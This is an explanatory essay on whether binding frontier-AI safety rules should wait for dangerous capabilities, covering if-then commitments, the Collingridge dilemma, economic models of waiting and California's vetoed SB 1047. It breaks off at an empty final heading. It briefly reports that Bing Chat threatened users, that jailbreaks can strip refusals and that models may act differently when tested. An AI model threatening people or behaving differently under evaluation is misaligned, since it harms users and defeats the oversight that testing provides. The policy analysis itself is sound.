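# Should binding AI rules wait until dangerous capabilities appear? The premature-regulation argument

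## The argument and its terms

The premature-regulation argument is that binding rules against AI catastrophe should wait until AI models show dangerous capabilities. Its proponents accept that AI could one day kill a great many people or slip out of human control. But they think the danger lies in later models and expect to see it coming, and they rely on conditional promises from AI companies in the meantime. The policy analyst Dean Ball made a case of this kind in a 2024 essay. That year, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a safety bill for the most powerful models.

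The position came under pressure in September 2026, when major developers backed an appeal by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, to slow frontier development because capabilities were outrunning safeguards and governance (White, 2026, *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*). Leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing the same month, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Others remain wary of new laws. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) considers an AI catastrophe fairly unlikely and would rather apply existing laws sector by sector.

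### Frontier models, catastrophe and thresholds

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. General-purpose means that the same model can write, program and answer questions in many fields, unlike a system that only recommends videos. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, used the term more narrowly, for highly capable models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. They stressed the "could", because many of the precautions they proposed apply before anyone knows whether a given model is dangerous. For a dispute about timing the plain sense works better, since the parties disagree about whether today's best models are dangerous. (Anderljung's group conceded that its own wording was too loose for a regulation, and suggested the computing power behind a model's training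 as a first way to pick out the models that matter.)

Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass deaths, very large damage or loss of human control over AI. Holden Karnofsky put figures on the damage in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. He looked for threats with a nontrivial likelihood of costing society more than $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of costing it more than $10 billion. The term excludes biased algorithms and ordinary online fraud, though both do harm now.

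A binding rule is a legal duty with penalties. A company's safety policy, however detailed, is a promise, and the company can change it.

A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a promise or a law requires stricter safeguards. Karnofsky calls such levels tripwires and lists six candidates. Two are advising a non-expert on producing and releasing a chemical or biological weapon, and helping a moderately resourced state deploy far more damaging ones. Two others are strengthening such a state's cyber operations, and greatly speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable new software flaws. The remaining two are making professional persuasion much more cost-effective, and automating research on AI itself. Developers look for these abilities with dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can give real help towards serious harm.

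### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise to have safeguards Y in place if a model reaches capability X, and to delay development or deployment if they are not. Karnofsky, who helped the evaluation nonprofit METR develop the idea in 2023, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. His main example concerns weapons advice.

Few people know how to make a given chemical or biological weapon, and fewer of those want to. The fear is that a model could act as an expert adviser, coaching any novice with access to it through the work. Karnofsky therefore sets the threshold at a model whose back-and-forth advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He roughly describes this person as probably having a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise, and suggests that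 a substantial chance might be anything above 10 percent.

Once a model crosses that line, the developer may release it only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to get the advice out of it. The developer must also store it so securely that terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain its weights, the learned numbers that make the model work. Both safeguards are needed. In 2024 users could get models to drop their refusals with certain patterns of dialogue, called jailbreaks, and someone who stole the weights could undo the refusal training without needing a jailbreak.

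A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither release nor store such a model until it can, and Karnofsky expects this to mean pausing further development once warning signs appear. These restrictions don't apply to models below the threshold, so how much developers must do to keep the promise depends on how soon the capability arrives. He thinks this makes it a workable compromise between people who disagree about the timing. Those who expect the capability soon also expect real safeguards soon, while those who doubt it will ever come expect developers to have to do little beyond testing. By the time he wrote, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published frameworks along these lines (Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy), and sixteen companies had said they would adopt one.

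Karnofsky wrote that developers should ultimately face stricter regulation than they would choose for themselves, and he did not offer voluntary promises as a replacement for law. He thought it was "likely too early" to prescribe particular commitments because the tests and safeguards were so new. His sample timeline ran from voluntary promises, through industry standards and outside audits, to regulation "imaginably as soon as two or so years from now", which would be about September 2026. Karnofsky wanted to wait for methods that work in practice, whereas the usual premature-regulation argument is for waiting until signs of danger appear. The methods could be ready well before or well after those signs.

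### Five premises

The argument rests on five premises:

1. Present models cannot cause a catastrophe.
2. Rules written now would be costly and badly aimed.
3. Evidence of danger will appear before the harm does.
4. Governments can act quickly once it appears.
5. If-then commitments are enough until then.

If today's models are harmless and rules written today would be clumsy, there is a reason to wait. But whether waiting is safe depends on whether evidence of danger comes early, governments act quickly, and companies keep their promises in the meantime.

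A few years ago, both sides largely agreed that existing models were harmless. Anderljung and colleagues, who wanted regulation, wrote in 2023 that the models then in use did not appear to have such dangerous capabilities, and Karnofsky wrote much the same in 2024. But those judgments covered only the models of the time, and each new model needs its own assessment. According to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a British think tank's summary of the expert report of that name, major developers released models with heightened safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. That is weaker evidence than a finding that the models would help. Still, anyone who wants rules to wait for danger should, by the same reasoning, support rules once they believe the danger has arrived.

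The best current example of a badly aimed rule may be a ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves the process of building better AI. Lorica asks whether such a ban would cover a developer who uses a coding agent to improve a training pipeline, or an agent that runs experiments and selects the best results. Without a clear and enforceable definition, he is not sure what it would prohibit. Karnofsky similarly expected that many of the evaluations and safeguards of 2024 could look ill-conceived after another year or two, and a statute might have fixed them in place. By contrast, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) argue in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* that being unprepared is far worse than preparing too early. They infer this from the scale of the possible harm and do not estimate the downsides of early rules.

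The expectation of early evidence comes from how evaluations work. Nobody can run the ideal test in the weapons example, which would give novices a model and basic equipment and count how many made and released a weapon. Developers set easier tasks instead, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly on these is unlikely to manage the real task, so the developer learns that the threshold is still some way off and can leave a buffer by acting when scores start to rise. Karnofsky warns that easy tests stop reassuring developers as models improve, because a model that passes them all may or may not be dangerous. He proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests that are practical to run, such as having the model walk an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. If a model does well on these, he thinks its developer should assume there is a strong possibility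 that it has the dangerous capability, and act accordingly.

Some people who want AI legislation soon, like some who want to wait, believe governments can act quickly. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) call for urgent legislation in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, and part of their case is that Congress "can move fast when it wants to".

The promoters of if-then commitments did not claim that they were sufficient. Bengio and colleagues asked companies to make them "to bridge the time until regulations are complete", and wanted governments to build up their powers at once. Karnofsky thought that voluntary commitments alone were unlikely to keep risks low, since in the long run they would not stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. He also described an escape clause that would let a developer drop its promise if a rival that had made no such promise came close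 to building more capable models. So the fifth premise requires only that the commitments hold for as long as the wait lasts.

### Three versions

People who share these premises disagree about how much law to allow now. The simplest position is to pass no law on catastrophic risk until someone has shown the danger. This position needs all five premises to hold fully, because company promises would be the only protection specific to AI in the meantime, and legislators would have to start drafting from scratch once the evidence arrived.

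A milder version is to require transparency now and leave safety standards for later. A transparency law legally requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, but it does not set a safety standard, so a developer with a weak plan can comply by publishing it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that governments should not postpone such laws for lack of evidence, because the laws help bring evidence to light.

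The remaining version is a conditional law, which a legislature passes now but whose strict duties begin only when a stated trigger is met. Bengio and colleagues call for policies that "automatically trigger when AI hits certain capability milestones", so that strict requirements take effect if progress is fast and relax if it slows. This amounts to an if-then commitment that the company cannot withdraw. The legislature does not need to act quickly, because it has already voted. But a conditional law depends just as much on early detection, since its strict duties begin only if someone notices that the trigger has been met, and lawmakers again have to write good rules in advance. Bengio and colleagues do not favor waiting, and they also want mandatory incident reporting and access for outside auditors from the start of a model's development. A conditional law can therefore draw support from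 people who reject most of the five premises.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The dispute draws on an older idea about technology in general. David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology, stated it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), in a passage that Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018). He wrote that people could control a technology in its early stages, but that "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" then to justify doing so. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

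The first half of the dilemma is about knowledge. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (Liebert and Schmidt, 2010) quotes Collingridge's view that a technology's future "cannot be foreseen in any detail" because it depends on many unknown factors. The second half is about power, and he called the difficulty entrenchment. As a technology spreads, other technologies come to depend on it, so changing one means changing many. Applied to AI, the knowledge half favours waiting and the power half favours acting. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a book on AI governance, describes the same choice, in which early action is easy but uncertain, while delay brings clarity but makes action harder.

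*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge did not think the dilemma insurmountable. His answer was to prefer choices that people can undo. Genus and Stirling describe several forms of this advice: keep more than one technical option open, favour decisions whose errors are easy to correct (he called this corrigibility), and avoid decisions that cannot be made in small steps. This advice does not clearly support either side of the debate over waiting. A modest rule that a legislature can amend looks more corrigible than a model whose weights anyone can download, but a statute can also become entrenched once an agency and the firms it regulates have organised themselves around its terms. Liebert and Schmidt remark that Collingridge was not very specific about what counts as "early" and "late", and much of the dispute over AI rules is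 about that timing.

### Three objections

Critics object to the premise that evidence will come before the harm, because thresholds are hard to detect in time. Bengio and colleagues write that evaluations can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out, because a slightly different setting or an enhancement after training may reveal it. People often discover what a model can do only after its release. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for the expert report, describes a newer difficulty. Models can change their behaviour depending on context, so a reassuring test result may not carry over to ordinary use. This objection applies to a conditional law as much as to a company's promise, since both depend on someone noticing the trigger.

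One objection to the premise that governments can act quickly is that the chance to legislate can pass. Hashim and colleagues are confident in Congress, but they call the prospects for a federal law "grim" if only a handful of months remain, and they look to the states for fast action. Collingridge's dilemma is another reason to doubt the premise. As *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, restates it, by the time a technology's risks are clear, groups with an interest in keeping it have formed and obstruct control. On that account, the shock that persuades legislators may come when opposition is strongest.

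One objection is that the words "until then" in the fifth premise could justify endless delay. Karnofsky concedes that it will probably never be possible to fully rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. Conversely, a model might pass even the hardest practical test and still lack the real capability, so a sceptic can always ask for another study. According to *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025), regulators often avoid the question of what evidence would be sufficient by postponing decisions until the "evidentiary burden" is satisfied. Someone who favours waiting can answer this objection by naming in advance the test result or date that would end the wait.

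## How much evidence to require before acting

Anyone who says in advance what evidence would justify binding rules must also decide how strong that evidence has to be, and a government can require too little or too much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Yoshua Bengio and his writing team, with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, calls this the "evidence dilemma". According to the report, AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report makes no policy recommendations, so it doesn't resolve the dilemma.

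The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned that a sudden leap in capabilities could make it impossible to reduce the risk afterwards. It suggested that early-warning systems might ease the dilemma between acting early and waiting for evidence. Under one design, new evidence of a risk triggers specific safeguards. Under the other, developers must provide evidence that a new model is safe before they release it. When nobody knows whether a model is dangerous, the first design lets the release go ahead, while the second delays it. If-then commitments and conditional laws both rely on triggers, so they favour the developer when evidence is lacking, unless the drafters define the trigger as a failure to rule the danger out.

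### A high bar for committal policy

In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), seventeen researchers, including Rishi Bommasani and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, argue that the evidence required should depend on how far a policy commits a government. If policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the risks behind it "should meet a high evidentiary standard". In the copy hosted by Stanford RegLab, a policy research group, they also warn that significant legislation without a clear understanding of the risks may do more harm than good.

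In the meantime, they wanted more research on risks, more transparency about how companies design and develop AI, and better tools for monitoring harm after release. They also set four milestones for researchers: classify the ways AI could cause harm, study the marginal risk of each (the danger AI adds to what people can already do without it), classify the possible policies, and draw up a blueprint that matches candidate policies to different conditions in society. If legislators had the blueprint and agreed with it, they would have much less to argue about when one of those conditions arose. But it would be a research document that no legislature had to follow.

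Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, three computer scientists, replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They call the milestones "extremely easy to agree with" but "unworkably vague", because nobody could tell when researchers had reached them. A government that waits for goals like these would not know when to act. A public database that classifies AI risks already existed when the seventeen published, and it arguably met the first milestone.

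Some people would require even more evidence. Casper and colleagues quote Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who wrote in 2024 that governments should regulate in new ways only once they understand AI's marginal risks. They also quote Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, who argue that estimates of the risk from artificial general intelligence are not meaningful because no past data exist to calibrate them. This criticism of the estimates is fair, but it would still hold just before the first catastrophe, so a government that waited for such data before legislating would act too late.

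### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues accept that policy needs evidence. But they argue that the evidence now available is biased towards showing little danger, so a high standard of evidence leads policymakers to miss some real risks.

Evidence about AI risks is limited partly because companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft's Bing Chat assistant sometimes threatened users after its launch in February 2023. Microsoft patched the problems but never published a report on the technical and institutional choices behind them, so outside researchers could not learn from the episode. Some effects are also hard to study in a laboratory. Researchers rely on benchmarks, which are standard tests, but a 2024 review found that many benchmarks meant to measure harmlessness mostly reflected a model's general ability. AI companies also fund and carry out much of the research.

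The argument most relevant to catastrophe is that a safe record is only weak evidence against a rare or unprecedented failure. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and that record helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. Those flights couldn't show whether a changed design or a colder launch day would be safe. The safety record of past frontier models is similarly limited as evidence about new ones, because the models change with every generation.

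Casper and colleagues compare today's calls for more evidence with older ones. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called the science "too uncertain to justify drastic action" on the climate. In 2024 members of Congress wrote a letter opposing California's bill in much the same terms. Casper and colleagues also cite a more encouraging case, the ozone layer, where scientists predicted the damage before anyone detected it, and the prediction prompted people to look for it.

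These parallels show that a reasonable-sounding request for proof can be badly wrong, but not how often, because Casper and colleagues picked cases in which the danger turned out to be real. The tobacco case also differs from AI because by 1965 doctors had data on a great many smokers who had died, whereas nobody has data on an AI catastrophe. The evidence for AI rules is therefore weaker, but a legislature also can't count on a slow accumulation of harm to change its mind.

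Casper and colleagues propose requiring different amounts of evidence for different kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient does for food. Process regulation limits how they go about it, as a duty to print nutrition facts does. The researchers concede that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules help produce the missing understanding.

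They list 15 measures that need no prior proof of harm. Governments would set up institutes to study AI risks. Developers would:

- register frontier models with the government, even those they do not release
- document each model's intended uses, the computing power they have and their security measures
- assess risks themselves and have an independent party do so too
- report on their plans to reduce risks and on what happens after release
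- state whether they have a procedure for shutting a model down
- label AI-generated content and report serious incidents

The remaining measures would help enforce the documentation requirements. Developers would give the authorities full copies and the public redacted ones, the law would protect whistleblowers, and courts could compare a defendant's documents with those of its competitors. Casper and colleagues think this comparison matters because lawyers now warn companies against writing dangers down, in case the documents come out in a lawsuit. A duty to write them down would remove that choice, and a company with unusually little safety documentation would have to explain why to a judge. By their count, in February 2025 the European Union had adopted nine of the 15 measures in full, and the United States had adopted one, a government institute.

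They also defend using computing power or cost to decide which developers must register, although both are poor measures of danger. If such a threshold catches the wrong company, that company does some unnecessary paperwork. The same mistake in a rule that forbids a release could do far more harm.

Two objections to the list of 15 measures are that it burdens developers and that information gathered now will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply to the first that the largest developers have already promised many of these steps. They reply to the second that legislators would still have to decide on stricter rules, and would do so because the information had persuaded them. The first reply is weaker, because an independent risk assessment costs much more than a registration form and a small developer may have promised nothing. A more basic limitation is that none of the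 measures would forbid a dangerous release. They make it more likely that someone notices the danger, but the legislature would still have to act.

The two camps have since moved closer. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025), who include many of the seventeen, now argue in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* that policy must help to generate evidence as well as follow it. They suggest that policymakers respond to expert disagreement about a category of risk by speeding up the research. The remaining dispute is mostly about how much evidence substantive rules should require. Stanford HAI's article about the paper, *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*, proposes that policymakers help scientists to form a consensus, but concedes that this will be difficult because the field is so divided. A legislature that required consensus before acting could wait a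 very long time.

### Building the state's capacity first

A government can also prepare to regulate without yet regulating. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, argues for this approach. It assumes there is a real possibility that, within ten years, AI will transform society as deeply as the industrial revolution did, and that nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or how best to govern them. It also assumes that a technology with such large military uses will eventually need some government oversight, and that governments will take years to build the capacity to provide it.

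The last assumption separates Winter and Bullock from people who would wait. Governments need years to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and write flexible legal powers. If they begin only once the danger is unmistakable, it will probably be too late for a proportionate response. An unprepared government might also regulate more harshly because it would be acting in a hurry and with poor information.

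On detailed safety rules, however, Winter and Bullock side with the premature-regulation argument. They think governments have been terrible at predicting technology, and that regulatory regimes are hard to change once in place. Their example is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, a US law on home taping that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost at once. They also suspect that excessive regulation of nuclear power led to many deaths by keeping dirtier sources of energy in use. These cases help balance those of tobacco and the climate. But Winter and Bullock also chose their cases knowing the outcomes, so the two lists together don't show how often early rules fail.

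Their programme overlaps with Casper's list. Companies would publish some information and report more sensitive details to a government agency, and auditors would later check companies' plans and whether they follow them. The law would protect employees who report a serious danger even when nobody has broken a law. Governments would test models themselves, write security standards for AI companies and pay enough to hire people who could work at those companies. Winter and Bullock expect the burden on industry to be tiny. They estimate that a reporting rule the Biden administration drafted, which the government later dropped, would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

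The word "radical" refers to the spending. They would accept a 95 percent chance that the money for a given measure is wasted, because a 5 percent chance of improving the outcome would repay it many times over. They also want laws that adapt, such as conditional rules, and would let an agency update the definition of a frontier model without going back to the legislature. The European Union's AI Act shows how hard it can be to define what a law covers. It applies to "models", and it is often unclear whether a company that modifies an existing model has made a new one.

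One objection is that officials with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock rely on oversight by elected politicians to guard against this. They also decline to recommend wider emergency powers, because a government could turn those against its opponents or a company it dislikes. As a result, officials who spotted a dangerous model might still lack the authority to stop its release, and would then have to ask Congress, which passed only 27 laws in 2023, to act. Their proposal therefore improves the chance of detecting a danger more than the chance of having a rule in time, unless legislators pass the triggered rules in advance.

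### The economics of waiting to learn

Economists were studying when to wait for information long before AI. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered wild land that someone might develop, when nobody yet knows how much people will value it in its natural state. A government that allows building today can't undo it if the land turns out to be precious, but one that waits can still allow building if the land turns out to have little value. Preserving the land for now therefore has an extra value, which economists call quasi-option value. The OECD describes it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists even for a decision-maker who is indifferent to risk.

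Applied to AI, the result can support either side, as can Collingridge's advice to prefer choices that people can undo. The result favours holding back the technology if AI systems are harder to undo than laws, and holding back the statute if laws are harder to undo. The OECD notes that the costs of a policy can be irreversible too.

Waiting also has to bring new information to be useful. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time whether or not anyone developed the land. That assumption fits AI only partly, because people learn much of what a model can do by building and using it. A ban on development would therefore stop some of the learning. The process rules that Casper and colleagues want would add to the learning without stopping development, so they are easier to defend on these grounds.

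Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, ask whether people who expect science to improve should take more or fewer precautions today. They compare two societies that face the same risk from a product that may be toxic. The damage grows with the total amount consumed over two periods. In only one of the societies will researchers learn more about the toxicity before the second period.

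The prospect of learning gives the first society reasons both to wait and to act early. It can put off sacrifices and later fit them to the true size of the danger, which Gollier and colleagues call "learn then act". But a society that plans to do this takes on more risk in the future, which is a reason to cut consumption early, or "act then learn". They prove that the reason to act early outweighs the reason to wait only if prudence is more than twice absolute risk aversion. Risk aversion is how much people dislike a gamble, and prudence is how strongly they respond to an uncertain future by saving more now.

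In a standard family of utility functions, a single number, γ, sets how much people dislike risks to a given share of their consumption. At consumption x, prudence is (γ + 1)/x and absolute risk aversion is γ/x, so the condition that prudence be more than twice absolute risk aversion holds only if γ is below 1. At 1 the two effects cancel. Above 1, a range that many economists find realistic, the prospect of better science is a reason for less prevention now. Gollier and colleagues call their conditions "quite restrictive but plausible". But in their model, damage builds up smoothly with use, which fits pollution better than a single AI release that lets someone start a pandemic.

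*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models, with AI in mind, how quickly an economy should adopt a new technology. Each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which the paper calls a "disaster", and some of the sectors that have switched would then be unable to switch back. Nobody knows at first whether a disaster will happen, but each year without one makes it look less likely. In the model, the best policy is to let a sector adopt once its immediate gain exceeds the expected loss, which depends on the chance of disaster, the chance of being unable to switch back and the size of the damage, with the least dangerous sectors adopting first.

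In one numerical example, society starts out believing there is a 20 percent chance of a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors that adopt the new technology would be unable to go back, and the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8 points. Faster progress slows adoption because the damage grows with the technology's power and a short delay matters little when the future gains are large. The result reverses for sectors where the possible damage is small compared with the output.

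Under their learning rule, with these numbers, five years without a disaster lower the estimated probability of one only from 20 percent to about 16 percent, and 20 years lower it to about 8 percent. People would learn faster from tests that reveal danger before any harm occurs, which is why so much of the premature-regulation argument depends on such tests.

Without regulation, companies adopt a new technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage they may cause. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a tax set separately for each sector could correct this. Where that is impractical, a government can still improve on having no regulation by barring the technology from the most dangerous sectors until the risk looks low enough. In their model, restrictions come first and loosen as society learns and grows more confident, whereas the premature-regulation argument puts learning before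 restrictions.

Their conclusion depends on several assumptions. They treat learning as independent of how widely people use the technology, although they say early use in a few sectors might help people learn to use it safely. If rules or other measures can prevent misuse, faster adoption can become the best course. They also stress that nobody knows the true values of the parameters that determine the outcome. Their economic model covers the adoption of a technology across an economy, whereas a catastrophe could follow from a single AI model trained by one company.

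Other economists reach different advice by changing their assumptions about what the regulator can know and do. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) considers a regulator who doesn't know how developers will learn about their technology and wants the best worst-case result. A fixed tax on risky research with a hard limit on experimentation achieves that result. Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, finds that after-the-fact tools, particularly liability for damage, work better than advance restrictions in many scenarios. Liability is much less effective in a catastrophe, though, because a company can't pay more in damages than it is worth.

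### A worked illustration

A small calculation combines these arguments. Its numbers are invented and only illustrate how the choice between an early and a later rule depends on them. Let p be the chance that later models are dangerous, H the harm they would do without any rule, and C the cost of a rule. An early rule prevents a share e1 of the harm. A later rule, written with better knowledge, prevents a larger share, e2. Let q be the chance that, if the danger is real, someone detects it and a rule is in force in time.

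A legislature that acts now pays C for certain and faces the harm that its rule fails to prevent, so its expected loss is C + pH(1 − e1). A legislature that waits pays for a rule only if the danger is real and the rule arrives in time. Its expected loss is pH(1 − q·e2) + pqC. Waiting is better when the second sum is smaller, which works out as:

pH(e1 − q·e2) < C(1 − pq)

If p = 0.1, H = 1,000, C = 10, e1 = 0.3 and e2 = 0.6, the condition becomes 30 − 60q < 10 − q, so waiting is better when q exceeds about 0.34. This threshold is fairly low because the later rule is twice as effective. If the early rule were equally effective, the threshold would be about 0.85.

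The threshold for q depends less on p than the public argument over AI risk might suggest. If p is below about 3 percent, the early rule isn't worth its cost, whatever q is. But raising p from 10 to 50 percent only raises the threshold from 0.34 to about 0.47. Two people who disagree widely about the danger could still agree on waiting if they both thought q was 0.7, or on acting if they both thought it was 0.2.

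The probability q is the product of two chances, the chance that someone detects the danger in time and the chance that the legislature then puts a rule in force in time. The first depends partly on tests of whether AI models can help with biological weapons, and the second depends partly on the speed of Congress. A conditional law raises the second chance to roughly 1 and leaves the first unchanged. The table gives expected losses for the numbers above, assuming that a legislature that waits acts in time in half of the cases where someone detects the danger. With no rule at all, the expected loss is 100.

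| Chance of detection in time | Early rule | Wait, then legislate | Conditional law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80.0 | 91.2 | 82.3 |
| 0.6 | 80.0 | 82.3 | 64.6 |
| 0.9 | 80.0 | 73.5 | 46.9 |

The conditional law always does better than plain waiting here, but it does worse than the early rule when detection is poor. The table also overstates the conditional law's benefit by assuming that its drafters know as much as those who legislate after the danger appears. If a law written in advance prevented only 40 percent of the harm, the chance of detection would have to be above about 0.51 for it to do better than the early rule.

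The calculation's largest omission is whether a legislature can undo an early rule. In the calculation, the legislature chooses one rule and keeps it. If it could instead pass the early rule now and replace it with the better one when the danger appeared, paying C again, waiting would be the better choice only if q were above about 0.67. An early rule is therefore much easier to justify if it can easily be replaced. If nobody can replace or repeal it, its true cost is higher than C, because companies go on paying even after the danger has proved imaginary.

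The calculation also treats q as fixed, although reporting duties and government testing could raise it at little cost. It leaves out false alarms, which would make a conditional law more expensive. It also weighs harm in proportion to its probability, so a 10 percent chance of losing 1,000 is as bad as a certain loss of 100. Many people would accept a certain loss larger than 100 to avoid that risk if the harm were a catastrophe from which nobody could recover, and they should require a stronger case for waiting.

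## California's vetoed safety bill, SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature passed an early AI safety rule, SB 1047, and the governor vetoed it. State Senator Scott Wiener had introduced the bill, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, in February. The Assembly passed it 49 to 15 and the Senate followed 29 to 9, according to his office's announcements *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. Legislators were still amending the text on 22 August, as LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) records, so several of the best-known objections concern earlier versions.

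### What the bill required

The bill applied to developers of very large models. Its final text, reproduced in the online archive AGORA as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for rented computing. The bill also applied to developers who trained a covered model further, if the extra training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the computing thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would rise only with inflation.

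SB 1047 aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also included death or damage on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and committed what would be a serious crime if a person did it. The definition covered other harms of comparable severity, but excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. This exclusion is a simple version of the marginal-risk test that some opponents of regulation wanted.

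Under SB 1047, before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and publish a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to say how the developer would test for critical harm and when it would shut the model down. Before release, the developer had to run the tests, record them in enough detail for others to repeat, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or materially enabling critical harm. It also had to report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours and, from 2026, pay for an independent audit every year. Companies that rented out large computing clusters had to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model. The bill also included legal protection for employees who reported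 dangers.

The bill would have let the Attorney General seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation, and up to 30 percent for later ones. These penalties would have applied only from January 2026, and only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. For other violations, the Attorney General could still have asked a court to order the developer to comply.

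SB 1047 would have required developers to test models above a certain size, but would have barred release only if the risk was too high. A developer whose model was harmless would have paid for the tests, audits and paperwork and then released it as planned. The bill was therefore closer to a conditional law than the word "premature" suggests. However, developers would have judged their own models, and a court might have decided only after a disaster whether they had taken reasonable care.

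### Who called it too early

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, made the argument most plainly. Its *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's requirements "are premature, and would duplicate the federal efforts". NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), from technology industry groups, called the harms "entirely theoretical" because nobody had yet used a model covered by the bill to cause mass casualties. Anjney Midha of Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) said that generative AI was "still super early" in an interview with his own firm, *SB 1047 what you need to know with Anjney Midha*. He also objected to regulating models at all, rather than the people who misuse them, and that objection would still apply as time passed.

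In a letter of 7 August (House Science Committee, 2024), Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat and her party's senior member on the committee, criticised "premature requirements based on underdeveloped science". She wrote that there were no standard tests that could confirm with confidence that a model might cause critical harm, and that the official guidance the bill relied on did not exist either. She saw little scientific evidence of mass-casualty risk from advanced models but ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation. She asked the legislature to set the bill aside for further study.

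Lofgren made two objections about timing. Better tests would answer her objection about the science even if no model ever became dangerous, and this objection is close to Karnofsky's reason for patience. Her objection that the risks were hypothetical is the premature-regulation argument itself, and it would lose its force only when someone demonstrated the danger. She also somewhat overstated the bill's requirements on guidance, at least in its final form, which required developers to consider official guidance and industry practice but not to follow them.

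The August amendments did not persuade Lofgren. In a letter to the Assembly's speaker on 19 August, she and Anna Eshoo, another California Democrat in the House, welcomed the new public reporting duties but still found a "lack of evidentiary basis for establishing such a restrictive law at this time" (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024). They also argued that federal controls on the physical tools needed to make weapons would do more good, and that the bill would drive developers away from releasing their models openly.

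Many opponents of SB 1047 objected to it for reasons other than timing. A business coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) agreed that regulation to promote AI safety was "critical", but opposed the bill's liability rules, customer checks and shutdown requirement. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer of OpenAI (2024), wrote that weapons risks were a national security matter for federal agencies, that states would compete with the federal government for scarce experts, and that the bill could push engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. By his argument, a state law would be wrong whenever it was passed, though a federal law might be welcome immediately. Counting all of the bill's opponents as people who wanted to wait for evidence would therefore overestimate support for waiting.

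### Ball's case for waiting

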